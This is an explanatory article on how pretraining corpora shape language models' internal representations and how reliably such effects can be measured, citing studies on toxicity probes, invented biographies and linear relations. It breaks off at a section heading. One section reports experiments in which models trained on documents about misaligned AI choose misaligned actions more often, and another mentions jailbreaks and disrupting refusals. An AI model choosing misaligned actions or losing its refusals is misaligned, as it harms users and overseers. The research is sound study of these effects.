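# How pretraining data shapes a language model's internal representations, and how reliably this can be measured

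## What does it mean for pretraining data to shape a representation?

A large language model is a neural network that learns to continue text. It does most of this learning in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The network processes a corpus of billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and training gradually adjusts its weights to better predict the next token. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant. By the end of pretraining, the network already encodes a lot about the text it processes, such as its language, its topic and whether it is abusive. Researchers call the pattern of numbers that carries this information a representation, and a growing body of research tries to attribute particular representations to particular aspects of the corpus.

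Developers choose the pretraining corpus, and they would like to know what that choice affects besides test scores. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person reflections on values to about a tenth of their pretraining documents. Their main results concern behaviour, specifically how the finished models choose in moral dilemmas and how often jailbreaks work on them. These results don't show what changed inside the models. A model might have formed a different concept of harm, or formed the usual one and learned to act on it differently. In the online discussion of a preliminary version, the team wrote that reliably measuring the effect of its pretraining on model internals was one of its main priorities.

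Developers commonly filter toxic text out of the pretraining corpus. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined internal representations because they suspected that a model that has seen hardly any toxic text forms a concept of toxicity that overlaps with unrelated concepts. Toxicity would then be hard to suppress later without damaging those other concepts.

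### What researchers measure inside a model

Toxic text is the running example here because several groups have looked for it inside models. When a transformer (the network design behind today's AI assistants) processes a comment, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. Much of the research concentrates on the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the vector at a given layer as the sum of the token's initial embedding and everything that attention heads and MLP blocks have added so far. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks, transform the information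 at a single position.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as toxicity has its own direction w in this space, and the dot product w·h roughly measures how strongly the concept is present in the activations h. To find w, researchers usually fit a linear probe. They collect activations on texts that people have labelled toxic or harmless, then fit the classifier σ(w·h + b), where b is a constant and σ converts any number into a probability. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) describes such a probe for GPT-2. The probe's input is the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) uses the same method on four models, with a dataset of 561,808 labelled comments.

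A probe that classifies well shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it. Steering tests whether it does: the researcher adds or subtracts a multiple of w in the activations while the model runs and observes how the output changes. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, subtracting the probe direction consistently lowered the toxicity scores of the models' outputs. Even when steering works, w may not capture the whole concept. In *GloSS over Toxicity* (2025), suppressing some of the vectors that promote toxicity had little effect because the remaining ones could still combine to produce it, which suggests a subspace of several dimensions rather than a single line. Barez and colleagues list other concepts that linear directions describe poorly, and treat the linear hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings.

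Models seem to encode many more concepts than the residual stream has dimensions, which is known as superposition. The concepts' directions must therefore overlap, so steering along one also shifts the model along others. Li and colleagues measure this overlap by a concept's entanglement, the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other concept's direction. In their toy model, 12 features share 4 dimensions, and even the best arrangement leaves some pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.43.

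Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to address this crowding without labels. An SAE is a small, separate network trained to express the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary, with a penalty for using many entries at once. These entries are called features. One feature might fire on insults, for example. Researchers identify what a feature responds to by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly.

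A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that use representations to produce a behaviour. The best-known example is the induction circuit. One attention head records, at each token, which token came before it. A later head uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. A circuit for toxicity would be the set of heads and MLP blocks that write the toxicity direction into the residual stream and turn it into abusive words.

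### The claim as a counterfactual

"The corpus shaped this representation" is a causal claim, and it needs an alternative corpus before it has a definite meaning. Take two corpora, D and D′, and some internal measurement T that yields a number for any trained model. Write T(D, s) for its value in a model that trained on D with seed s, where the seed is the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data. The effect of moving from D to D′ is then

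Δ = (mean over seeds of T(D′, s)) − (mean over seeds of T(D, s)).

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, D is C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and D′ is C4 mixed with posts from the forum 4chan, which make up at most 25% of the data. T could be the average accuracy of toxicity probes across all 384 attention heads of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model.

T has to be something that can be compared across separately trained models, which rules out many obvious candidates. The coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary, because rotating them all and adjusting the weights to match leaves the computation unchanged. Subtracting one model's toxicity direction from another's is therefore meaningless unless the two spaces are aligned first. Attention head numbers can't be matched across models either, since nothing in the architecture makes the third head of a layer do the same job in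 two runs. Probe accuracy avoids these problems, as does entanglement, which compares directions within a single model.

Keeping "everything else equal" also requires choosing what to hold constant. Li and colleagues held the amount of clean text constant, so that no effect could come from having less of it. Their corpora therefore grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the models trained on the most 4chan text also trained on the most text overall. Replacing clean text with 4chan text would have kept the total constant but reduced the amount of clean text. Both designs estimate a legitimate Δ, but for slightly different pairs of corpora.

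### Why one model from each corpus is not enough

Averaging over seeds takes the most compute of any part of the definition, and researchers skip it most often. Suppose a team trains one model on each corpus and subtracts the first model's measurement from the second's. The result is Δ plus the second run's deviation from its mean, minus the first run's deviation from its own. If independent runs of either recipe vary around their mean with standard deviation σ, the error in that difference has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ. With n runs per corpus, it shrinks to σ√(2/n). With only one run per corpus, the team cannot estimate σ, so it cannot tell whether the difference is large relative to the variation between runs.

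*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an artifact, one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. The researchers pretrained BERT, an early language model, 25 times, changing only the random seed. They then trained a small classifier on top of each frozen model to decide whom a pronoun refers to, and measured gender bias as the correlation between the gender skew in the classifier's predictions for each occupation and real employment statistics. Accuracy varied little between seeds (62.6% ± 1.2), but the bias score ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Much of that spread came from the pretraining seed, and some came from training the classifier.

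Sellam and colleagues also continued pretraining each model on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped. This clearly lowered the bias score, by 0.162 on average, but the new scores ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, which overlaps with the original range. Anyone who compared an original model that happened to score low with a further-trained model that happened to score high would have concluded that swapping pronouns increases bias.

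Using the same seed for both corpora probably does not remove the seed's effect from the comparison. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on a synthetic geography task, changing only the seed, and scored each by how well it generalised after fine-tuning. They then crossed the initial weights and data orders from ten of the runs. A run's original score predicted neither how its initial weights would do with another order nor how its order would do with other weights. If the seed's effect depends on the combination of the two, identical initial weights do little to cancel it once the data changes. This evidence comes from a small synthetic setting, and the score measures the representation only indirectly.

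Li and colleagues trained two models on each data mix, using different random seeds. Their main probe comparison uses one model trained without 4chan data and one trained with 25% 4chan data, and finds higher average probe accuracy in the second (p = 0.0002). Averaging over 384 attention heads makes the comparison of these two models fairly precise, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary across seeds. The p-value therefore applies only to these two models, and more training runs are needed to tell whether the data mixes cause the difference.

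### Three claims that often run together

Someone who says a model got a representation from its pretraining data may mean that it came from a property of the corpus, from particular documents, or from a stretch of training. Good evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another.

Δ fits the statement about a corpus property, such as the share of toxic text. We can use it without knowing which forum posts caused the effect.

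Measuring the effect of a single document requires a finer comparison, which can be adapted from *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). Researchers train many models on random subsets of a corpus. They then take the average performance on document x of the models trained with x and subtract the average for the models trained without it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition so that the average covers the randomness of training as well as the choice of subset. Replacing performance on x with an internal measurement T gives the effect of one document on a representation. This effect can be near zero for every document even when Δ is large, because thousands of abusive posts can substitute for one another. In that case the effect should be attributed to the group, and a ranked list of documents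 would be misleading.

Claims about when a component forms rely on checkpoints, the copies of the weights that some developers save during training. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked attention heads that attend to the preceding token, using nine seeds of each of four models in the open Pythia family. These heads tended to emerge at around 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens, regardless of seed, though their position in the network was less consistent. This is solid evidence about when the heads form, but it doesn't show what in the corpus they need, because all the runs used the same corpus. Perhaps almost any running text would produce them.

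A different experiment varies when a model sees the same material, showing it early in one training run and late in another, as Minder and colleagues do in one comparison. This tests whether the timing of exposure affects the final model. It doesn't establish when a representation forms, which could be long after the exposure that made the difference.

### Other sources of error

T can depend on the choice of test inputs as well as the seed. The bias score of Sellam and colleagues rests on 60 occupations, and another 60 would have given somewhat different numbers. They checked how much this matters by comparing the models with continued training on swapped pronouns (mean bias 0.256) with 25 new models trained on swapped text from the start (0.192). When their statistical test allowed for chance in the seeds alone, the difference appeared statistically significant (p = 0.005). Allowing for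 chance in the occupations alone gave p = 0.053, and allowing for both gave p = 0.132. A researcher who trains many models but tests them all on one short list of prompts can therefore still be badly overconfident.

The measuring tool also introduces error. A toxicity probe depends on the comments used to fit it and on what the annotators counted as toxic. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is itself a network trained from a random seed, so a second SAE trained on the same activations with a different seed may yield a different dictionary.

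The architecture can also produce features without any training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted SAEs to Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described each feature in words, and the score measured how well the description picked out the tokens on which the feature fires. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, particularly at the larger sizes. But the features differed in a way the scores did not capture. In random networks they tended to fire on one token or a handful, while in trained networks they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

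The same effect can occur with a toxicity probe. A random network's activations still carry information about which words are in the comment, and slurs alone could raise a probe's accuracy above chance. Anyone who reports a probe's accuracy as something the model learned therefore also needs to report the accuracy on an untrained network. For Δ, the subtraction removes any contribution from the architecture that is the same under both corpora, but if T reflects little besides the architecture, Δ will be near zero however much the corpus changed the model. An untrained network is therefore also useful for checking T before trusting a null result.

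Some measurements pass that check. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output feature of a computation responds to a small change in each input feature, and finds that it was always substantially sparser for trained networks than for random ones. The choice of untrained network also matters. Heap and colleagues found that copies with random weights on the same scale as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than Pythia's saved starting point did, so the starting point is the easier baseline to beat.

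## What happens inside models that are pretrained on deliberately changed data?

The most direct way to learn how a corpus affects a model's internals is to change the corpus and train again. If the runs differ only in their data and seeds, the average difference in an internal measurement estimates the effect Δ. But retraining can take a lot of compute. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied how much text about AI its models trained on, and each 6.9-billion-parameter run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Partly for this reason, the most detailed measurements of internals come from small models trained on data from artificial worlds, while experiments on realistic corpora mostly measure the finished models' behavior.

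### Keeping everything else equal

Deleting documents from a corpus changes the training process as well as the content. If a team removes every harmful document, the run becomes shorter unless the team replaces them with other text. The remaining documents also move to earlier training steps and land in different batches (the groups of sequences that training processes together before each weight update). Any of these changes might shift an internal measurement, even though they are unrelated to harm.

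Minder and colleagues avoid most of these problems in the filtered version of their model. They score every document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) with an automatic classifier and treat a score of 3 or more as harmful. Harmful documents make up 27.6 billion of the 500 billion tokens. The filtered model goes through the same batches in the same order as the ordinary model, but training ignores its prediction errors on harmful documents (it masks their loss). Each harmful document also has a 2,048-token window to itself, so the model never uses it as context for predicting another document. Harmful documents therefore contribute nothing to the weight updates.

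The first-person reflections used to train the team's other models follow the same principle. Reflections average 53 tokens, and each sits at a random point in its document. The model can't use a reflection when predicting the text after it, and the later tokens keep their original position numbers, so the model still trains on the original document as if nothing had been inserted.

No design holds everything constant, though. Masking leaves the filtered model with about 5.5% fewer tokens to learn from. Tice and colleagues kept their filtered model's token budget at 500 billion by repeating some of the documents that passed the filter, so it trained on only 453.5 billion distinct tokens. Li and colleagues held the clean text constant and let the total amount of text grow. A control run could show whether the choice of design matters. For example, a team could mask an equal amount of randomly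 chosen harmless text and check whether the internal measurement changes.

The content of a filtered corpus also depends on how accurate the filter is. When Minder and colleagues had a stronger model re-examine 975 documents with the top harm score, it confirmed 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign. Typical false alarms were domain registration records, safety data sheets and source code. The filter therefore removed a good deal of harmless text, and any difference between the filtered model and the ordinary one is the effect of losing both harmful and harmless text.

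Comparisons of timing raise a similar problem. One of the team's models is trained on reflections only during midtraining, the last part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. Another is trained on them from the start, and both models learn from exactly the same tokens. But the first model's midtraining packs only one document into each window, so it ran for 72,895 steps, compared with about 25,000 for the ordinary final stage. The two models therefore differ in the length of their last stage as well as in when the reflections were introduced.

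### Biographies and where a model stores a fact

An early experiment with biographies of invented people shows clearly how data changes a model's internals. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) made up 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence uses one of about 50 templates for its attribute. In the basic corpus, every person has one biography, the sentences follow a fixed order, and the name appears only at the start. Fifteen altered corpora present the same facts but reword the biographies, shuffle the sentences, repeat the full name in place of pronouns, or combine these changes. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained GPT-2-style models with 124 million parameters from scratch, using the same architecture and training settings for every corpus.

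They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. A model pretrained on the basic corpus answered 9.7% correctly. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy rose to 96.6%. The basic model had memorised its corpus, since it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy when given the preceding text of the biography, but it couldn't retrieve most of the facts from a question that supplied only a name. A model more than five times as large, after 1,350 passes through the data, did no better.

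To see why, Allen-Zhu and Li tested where in a biography each attribute can be predicted from the model's activations. They froze the pretrained network and trained classifiers on its last layer at six positions, each just before one of the attributes. If a classifier can identify the employer at the first position, before any attribute has appeared, the model must have linked the employer to the name. After pretraining on the basic corpus, accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2% until the position right before the employer, where it rose to nearly 100%. Always guessing the most common employer would give 1.5%. After pretraining on the reworded and shuffled biographies, the classifiers identified all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy from the first position.

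The training objective may explain this. In the basic corpus, the model can predict a person's employer from all the facts before it, including birth date, birth city and university, so training doesn't push it to link the employer to the name alone. When the sentences are shuffled, the employer sometimes comes first, and the model has only the name to predict it from. In another corpus, used to test this explanation, pairs of sentences were shuffled but the order within each pair was kept, so the birth date always came before the birth city. As expected, the classifier identified the birth city much more accurately once the birth date had appeared.

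The team also gave the models only a person's name, with no biography, and trained a classifier to predict the six attributes. Its accuracy closely tracked how well each model later answered questions. These classifiers aren't purely linear probes, because the team also allowed small changes to the model's embedding layer. In principle, those extra parameters could account for some of the accuracy. But the same kind of classifier failed on models trained on the basic corpus, so its flexibility alone can't explain the difference between the models.

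Training on five wordings of each person's biography, with the facts in a fixed order, brought question accuracy to 41%. Training on five shuffled copies of the same sentences brought it to 70%. When each person had only one biography, shuffling its sentences once lowered accuracy to 4.4%. The model probably needs to be trained on the same person's facts in several orders, not just on biographies whose order differs from person to person.

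Yet varied text about some people can also improve how a model stores facts about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, and left the text about the original people unchanged. They fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, and the probes indicated that the model now tied those people's facts more directly to their names. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect. So the way a model stores one person's employer can depend on documents that never mention that person.

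An effect this large is hard to attribute to the random seed. It also follows a pattern across many corpora, and the team found similar results with the Llama architecture and with more natural biographies written by a language model. It is less clear whether the effect carries over to ordinary pretraining. These models were trained for hundreds of passes over a small, repetitive corpus. Web text already describes well-known people in many ways, so the finding probably matters most for facts that appear in only one form.

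### Adding toxic text to a web corpus

Li and colleagues studied a concept that developers care about rather than invented facts, but they began with a toy model because measuring entanglement requires a complete list of the model's concepts. They produced the toy data with three simple sequence generators (cyclic Markov chains) that share an alphabet of four symbols. Each generator produces four distinct sequences, and each sequence counts as one feature, so the toy transformer has 12 features sharing four dimensions.

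For N directions in M dimensions, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

With N = 12 and M = 4, this gives the minimum of 0.43 mentioned earlier. The team then made one generator rarer than the others, varied how much data it supplied, and trained ten models with different seeds on each dataset. They used probes to find each feature's direction. The trained models stayed well above the theoretical minimum, and Li and colleagues put the natural level of entanglement in this space at around 0.8. The rare generator's features were more entangled than the rest when it supplied little data, and their entanglement fell towards the others' average as its share of the data grew.

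A plausible reason is that overlap causes prediction errors, but errors on a rare sequence add little to the total loss, so giving that sequence its own direction would reduce the loss only slightly. The team suspected that the same thing happens to toxicity when developers filter a corpus.

To test this on real text, the team trained twelve OLMo models, two on each of six data mixes containing from 0% to 25% 4chan posts, in steps of five percentage points. Each toxicity probe classified texts using one attention head's activations at the last token. The 8,960 texts came from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups. Average accuracy was higher for the models trained with 25% 4chan data than for those trained with none, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.67 to 1.18 (these must be percentage points, since a proportion can't rise by more than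 1).

An average gain of about one point is small. Li and colleagues put more weight on the 4chan model having more heads with high accuracy, because their later steering acts only on the most accurate heads. They also counted the toxic items among the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction in the residual stream, and found about 6 in the clean model and about 11 in the 4chan model. This fits their hypothesis, but the count depends on a judgement about which items are toxic.

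Li and colleagues conclude that toxicity becomes less entangled in OLMo as toxic data increases, but they measured entanglement only in the toy model. Probe accuracy is not a substitute for that measurement, because a direction could separate toxic from harmless text very well and still overlap heavily with the direction for, say, politics or informal speech. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a real model, so entanglement can't be measured exactly there, but the team could have compared the toxicity direction with a few dozen others in each model.

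Why the probes worked better is also uncertain. The model with 25% 4chan data trained on 28% more text in total, which may have contributed. The team compared scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after equal numbers of training tokens and found little difference (31.2% without 4chan data, 31.4% with the most), but they don't report the same comparison for the probes. 4chan posts are also informal and argumentative as well as toxic. Training a model with the same amount of text from a politer forum would help to show which of these properties the probes respond to.

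### Does the toxic data make detoxification easier?

The practical claim of Li and colleagues is about making the models less toxic. Their main method, inference-time intervention, steers a model by shifting the outputs of the 30 selected attention heads along probe directions while it generates text. They tested it at three strengths on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic text. An automatic scorer rated the outputs from 0 to 100. The table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained with 10% 4chan data. Loss is prediction error on ordinary web text, and its rise shows how much the steering damages the model.

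| Steering | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model, but at every steering strength it is less toxic. The same nominal strength also damages the 4chan model more, however, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model give nearly the same loss (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) and slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.28 against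 13.33). Under weak steering, the 4chan model has a lower loss than the clean model under medium steering, is less toxic on ToxiGen, and is about equally toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. The benefit seems real for weak steering, but for stronger steering it depends on the test.

The benefit of adding toxic pretraining data also extends beyond steering. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. After DPO, the model pretrained on clean data had a ToxiGen toxicity score of 38.86, and the model pretrained with 10% 4chan data scored 27.45. The gap was much smaller after supervised fine-tuning, at 39.27 for the clean model and 37.62 for the 4chan model. Neither method uses the toxicity probes, so the DPO result makes it less likely that the whole benefit comes from the particular steering method.

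It is less clear whether the better internal representation causes this benefit. With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%, then climbed again but stayed below the clean model's level. The probe comparison used the model trained on 25% 4chan data, and Li and colleagues don't report probe accuracy at 10%, so readers can't check whether the mix that is easiest to detoxify also has the best toxicity representation. If probe accuracy keeps rising up to 25% while steering gets worse, something other than the quality of the representation must also affect how well steering works.

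### Larger models, measured mostly by behaviour

Tice and colleagues asked whether models become misaligned partly because they train on so much text about misaligned AI. They compared four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then another 50 billion in midtraining. The first used the unfiltered corpus. The second used a corpus filtered with a blocklist that removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two used the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems chose the aligned action in the documents for one version and the misaligned action in those for the other.

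The team tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. On the scenarios for which it had generated matching synthetic documents, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering lowered this to 31%, documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51%, and documents about aligned AI lowered it to 9%. On scenarios without matching documents, the rates were 40% for the unfiltered model, 22% after filtering, 40% with the misaligned documents and 6% with the aligned ones. The aligned documents therefore reduced misaligned choices on both sets, while the misaligned documents increased them only on the scenarios they matched.

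After identical post-training, and with a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, against 9% for the model with aligned documents. The model with misaligned documents was also less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues cite the 4chan results as a possible explanation, since post-training may more easily target bad behaviour that a model has learned well. Although the outcomes are similar, they could come from different internal changes, and these misalignment rates don't measure whether the model formed a clearer concept of misalignment.

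The error bars cover only eight ways of formatting the prompts, so they don't measure how much the rates would vary between training runs. For the unfiltered baseline, the team took a pretrained checkpoint from an earlier project and added the midtraining stage, so any unnoticed difference between the two pretraining runs would also affect the comparison. The drop from 45% to 9% is probably too large for either problem to explain, but the rise from 45% to 51% is much less certain.

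Minder and colleagues trained five versions of their model at each of two sizes, 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and 3 billion parameters on 500 billion. Two are the ordinary and filtered versions, and the other three add reflections throughout pretraining, only in midtraining, or in both. All five then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in the style of the reflections. The reflections follow a written constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty and privacy, and in one test the model has to choose which of four actions complies with it.

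At the larger size, the model with reflections throughout pretraining got 66.7% of the constitution questions right, and the ordinary model got 55.2%. In a separate set of moral dilemmas, the model with reflections chose the risky option 18.2 percentage points less often. Adding reflections only in midtraining made the model more resistant to jailbreaks but didn't improve its behaviour in the dilemmas. At the smaller size, the scores on the constitution questions were 37% and 26%, with 25% expected from guessing, and the gap in the dilemmas was only about two percentage points. The team takes the wider gap in the dilemmas at the larger size as a sign that the benefit grows with scale. With one run per version at each size, it might also reflect variation between runs.

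The two projects partly disagree about when the changed data has to be added. Tice and colleagues report that adding their synthetic documents only in midtraining captures most of the benefit, whereas Minder and colleagues find that their constitution and dilemma results need the data from the start. Both findings could be right, since the projects used different documents, tests and post-training, but the disagreement makes it too early to state a general rule about when models acquire values.

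Minder and colleagues found indirect evidence of how such data changes a model's internals. Before post-training, the model with reflections and the ordinary model scored almost the same on the constitution test, 52.1% and 49.3% (p = 0.23). Most of the gap appeared after both received the same post-training. Apparently the reflections had changed the model in a way that did not show up on the test until post-training connected it to the assistant's behaviour. In another experiment that supports this reading, the team removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The ordinary model then never cited that article, while the model with reflections still did so at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles, so it must have kept that knowledge from pretraining.

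We can infer from this evidence that something persisted, but not what form it took. The model might have a new direction for its assistant persona, a stronger link between existing concepts, or just a memory of the articles. Here too, the seed could have affected the gap in scores. Yang and Park's small transformers shared a corpus and differed only in seed, yet they generalised differently after fine-tuning. A gap that appears during post-training therefore doesn't by itself prove that the data caused it.

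Minder and colleagues intervene on their models' internals only in a robustness test. Disrupting refusals removed most of the resistance to jailbreaks in every version, but the models with reflections from the start kept their lead on the constitution and dilemma tests. The models with reflections lost the most resistance, and the team suggests that stronger alignment may have given them a sharper representation of harmful behaviour. This explanation resembles the hypothesis about 4chan data, and probes could test it, but the team doesn't compare probes or any other measure of representations across the five versions. They list their use of a single configuration and seed as a limitation, and their confidence intervals don't include variation between training runs.

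### What the interventions establish

The best-supported internal effect in these four studies is that the wording and order of facts in the corpus determine where a model's activations make those facts available. The evidence comes from models of at most a few hundred million parameters trained on invented biographies. The link between rarity and entanglement was tested with ten seeds per data mix, but only in a toy transformer with a four-dimensional residual stream. The only comparison involving a recognisable concept in language models trained on real text is between two one-billion-parameter models, and it found a slight improvement in toxicity probes. The experiments at 1.7, 3 and 6.9 billion parameters give good reason to think that pretraining data has lasting effects on behaviour, but the internal changes behind those effects are still largely unknown.

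Researchers could improve some of this evidence without any new pretraining. Li and colleagues trained twelve models but report probe comparisons for only two. Fitting the same probes to all twelve would show whether accuracy rises steadily with the share of toxic text and roughly how much it differs between two seeds of the same mix. Minder and colleagues have released their data, models and pretraining checkpoints, so other researchers can look for the difference that the behavioural tests missed and find out when it first appears in training.

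## What can released corpora and saved checkpoints show without new training?

Few groups can afford to pretrain a model several times. But some developers publish a model's pretraining corpus along with checkpoints from the run, and other researchers can study these without training a new language model. They can count how often something appears in the corpus and compare the counts with measurements of the model's internals. They can also repeat a measurement on many checkpoints to find out when the result changes. Both methods work on models with billions of parameters trained on trillions of tokens, well beyond the scale at which researchers have compared the internals of models trained on altered corpora. But the researchers don't control what varies, so alternative explanations are harder to rule out.

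### Testing whether a relation is linear

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked why models encode some kinds of fact linearly but not others. They studied relations, sets of facts with the same form, such as the capital of each country, where each fact has a subject (France) and an object (Paris). Earlier work had found that a linear map reproduces over 80% of a model's answers about countries' largest cities, but under 30% of its answers about which constellations stars belong to.

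The test treats part of the model as a function. Its input s is the hidden state (the activation vector) of the subject at a middle layer, and its output o is the final hidden state from which the model predicts the object. The real function passes through many nonlinear layers. Merullo and colleagues approximate it with

o ≈ Ws + b.

They compute W from the model's own Jacobians. For one fact, the Jacobian ∂o/∂s measures how much each coordinate of o changes when each coordinate of s changes slightly. W is the average Jacobian over eight facts, and b is the average of o − (∂o/∂s)s over the same facts. Since W tends to underestimate the slope, they multiply it by a constant chosen for each relation. If the model encodes the relation linearly, a map built from eight countries should also work for the other countries.

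Two scores measure how well the map works. Faithfulness is how often the map leads to the same predicted object as the full model. Causality is how often an edit calculated from the map changes the model's answer to the intended one. For example, if the model predicts that Miles Davis plays the trumpet, the researchers use an approximate inverse of W to calculate an edit to the model's representation of him that should change the answer to "guitar", then apply it while the model runs. Merullo and colleagues mostly rely on causality, because a model early in training may give the same answer to almost every question, and a map that always produced that answer would be highly faithful without capturing the relation.

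### Counting facts in two trillion tokens

The team analysed 24 factual relations, with about 10,000 subjects and objects in total. They dropped a 25th, which matches landmarks to continents, because 74% of its answers were Antarctica.

The team counted a co-occurrence whenever a subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence. OLMo's developers publish enough information to reconstruct the training batches in order, so the team could count exactly how often each pair had appeared by any checkpoint. Searching the roughly two trillion tokens took about a day on 900 CPUs. GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, has a public corpus but no record of its batches, so the team used an existing index to count co-occurrences within whole documents instead. On OLMo's corpus, the two methods agreed closely, although whole documents gave slightly higher counts because many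 are longer than a training sequence.

A sequence can mention both France and Paris without stating how they are related; it may be about a football match, for example. Merullo and colleagues rely on earlier research that found co-occurrence to be a good proxy for factual relations. They are less confident in it for commonsense relations, such as which job involves a given task. Co-occurrence also correlated less strongly with causality for those relations, at 0.42.

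For the factual relations, the team measured eight checkpoints of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, saved between 41 billion and about 2 trillion tokens into training. Linearity, measured by a relation's causality score, correlated more strongly with the logarithm of the average number of times subject and object appeared together (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

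The team also looked for the co-occurrence count above which average causality exceeds 0.9. It was 1,097 for GPT-J, 1,998 for the larger OLMo and 4,447 for the smaller one. In the OLMo models, relations that passed this threshold had high causality whether they passed it early or late in training, and some were already highly linear at 41 billion tokens. Counts grow during a run along with everything else the model learns, but the overall amount of training can't alone explain the linearity, because frequent relations became linear much earlier than rare ones.

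A model can also answer factual questions correctly without this linear structure. Stars and their constellations co-occur only about 21 times on average, yet the larger OLMo answers 84% of questions about them correctly when its prompt includes five solved examples, while its causality score for the relation is only 44%. Early in training, causality can instead exceed accuracy. At one point, the relation between foods and their countries of origin had a causality score of 65% but an accuracy of 42%. By the end of training, causality and accuracy differed by an average of 11 percentage points or less.

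### What else could explain the correlation?

Merullo and colleagues state that they cannot draw causal conclusions, which would require pretraining on altered corpora. The most serious confounder is probably variety of wording. A corpus that mentions France and Paris together thousands of times also mentions them in many different sentences. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies of invented people, rewording and reordering the same facts determined whether a model linked them to a person's name. Merullo and colleagues speculate that how a fact is presented matters little for linearity, but their counts don't separate repetition from variety. Two thousand copies of one sentence might have a much smaller effect than two thousand different sentences. Researchers could study this without retraining by comparing relations with similar counts but different proportions of near-duplicate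 text.

The type of relation could also matter. Several of the most linear relations link a country to its capital, language or largest city. These relations are frequent in the corpus, but they might also be easier to approximate linearly for some other reason. With only 24 relations, a few of this kind could account for much of the correlation. Measuring the same relations at eight checkpoints doesn't help, because it adds no new relations.

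Comparisons between released models are even less certain. The smaller OLMo's higher threshold suggests that small models need more exposure to a fact, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to establish this. GPT-J was also trained on a different corpus from the OLMo models, and the team counted its co-occurrences differently. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) note that studies of existing models confound the corpus with the training recipe, scale and training history. They avoided this by training new models on four corpora, but they measured the models' benchmark accuracy rather than their internals.

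### Predicting word counts from another model's internals

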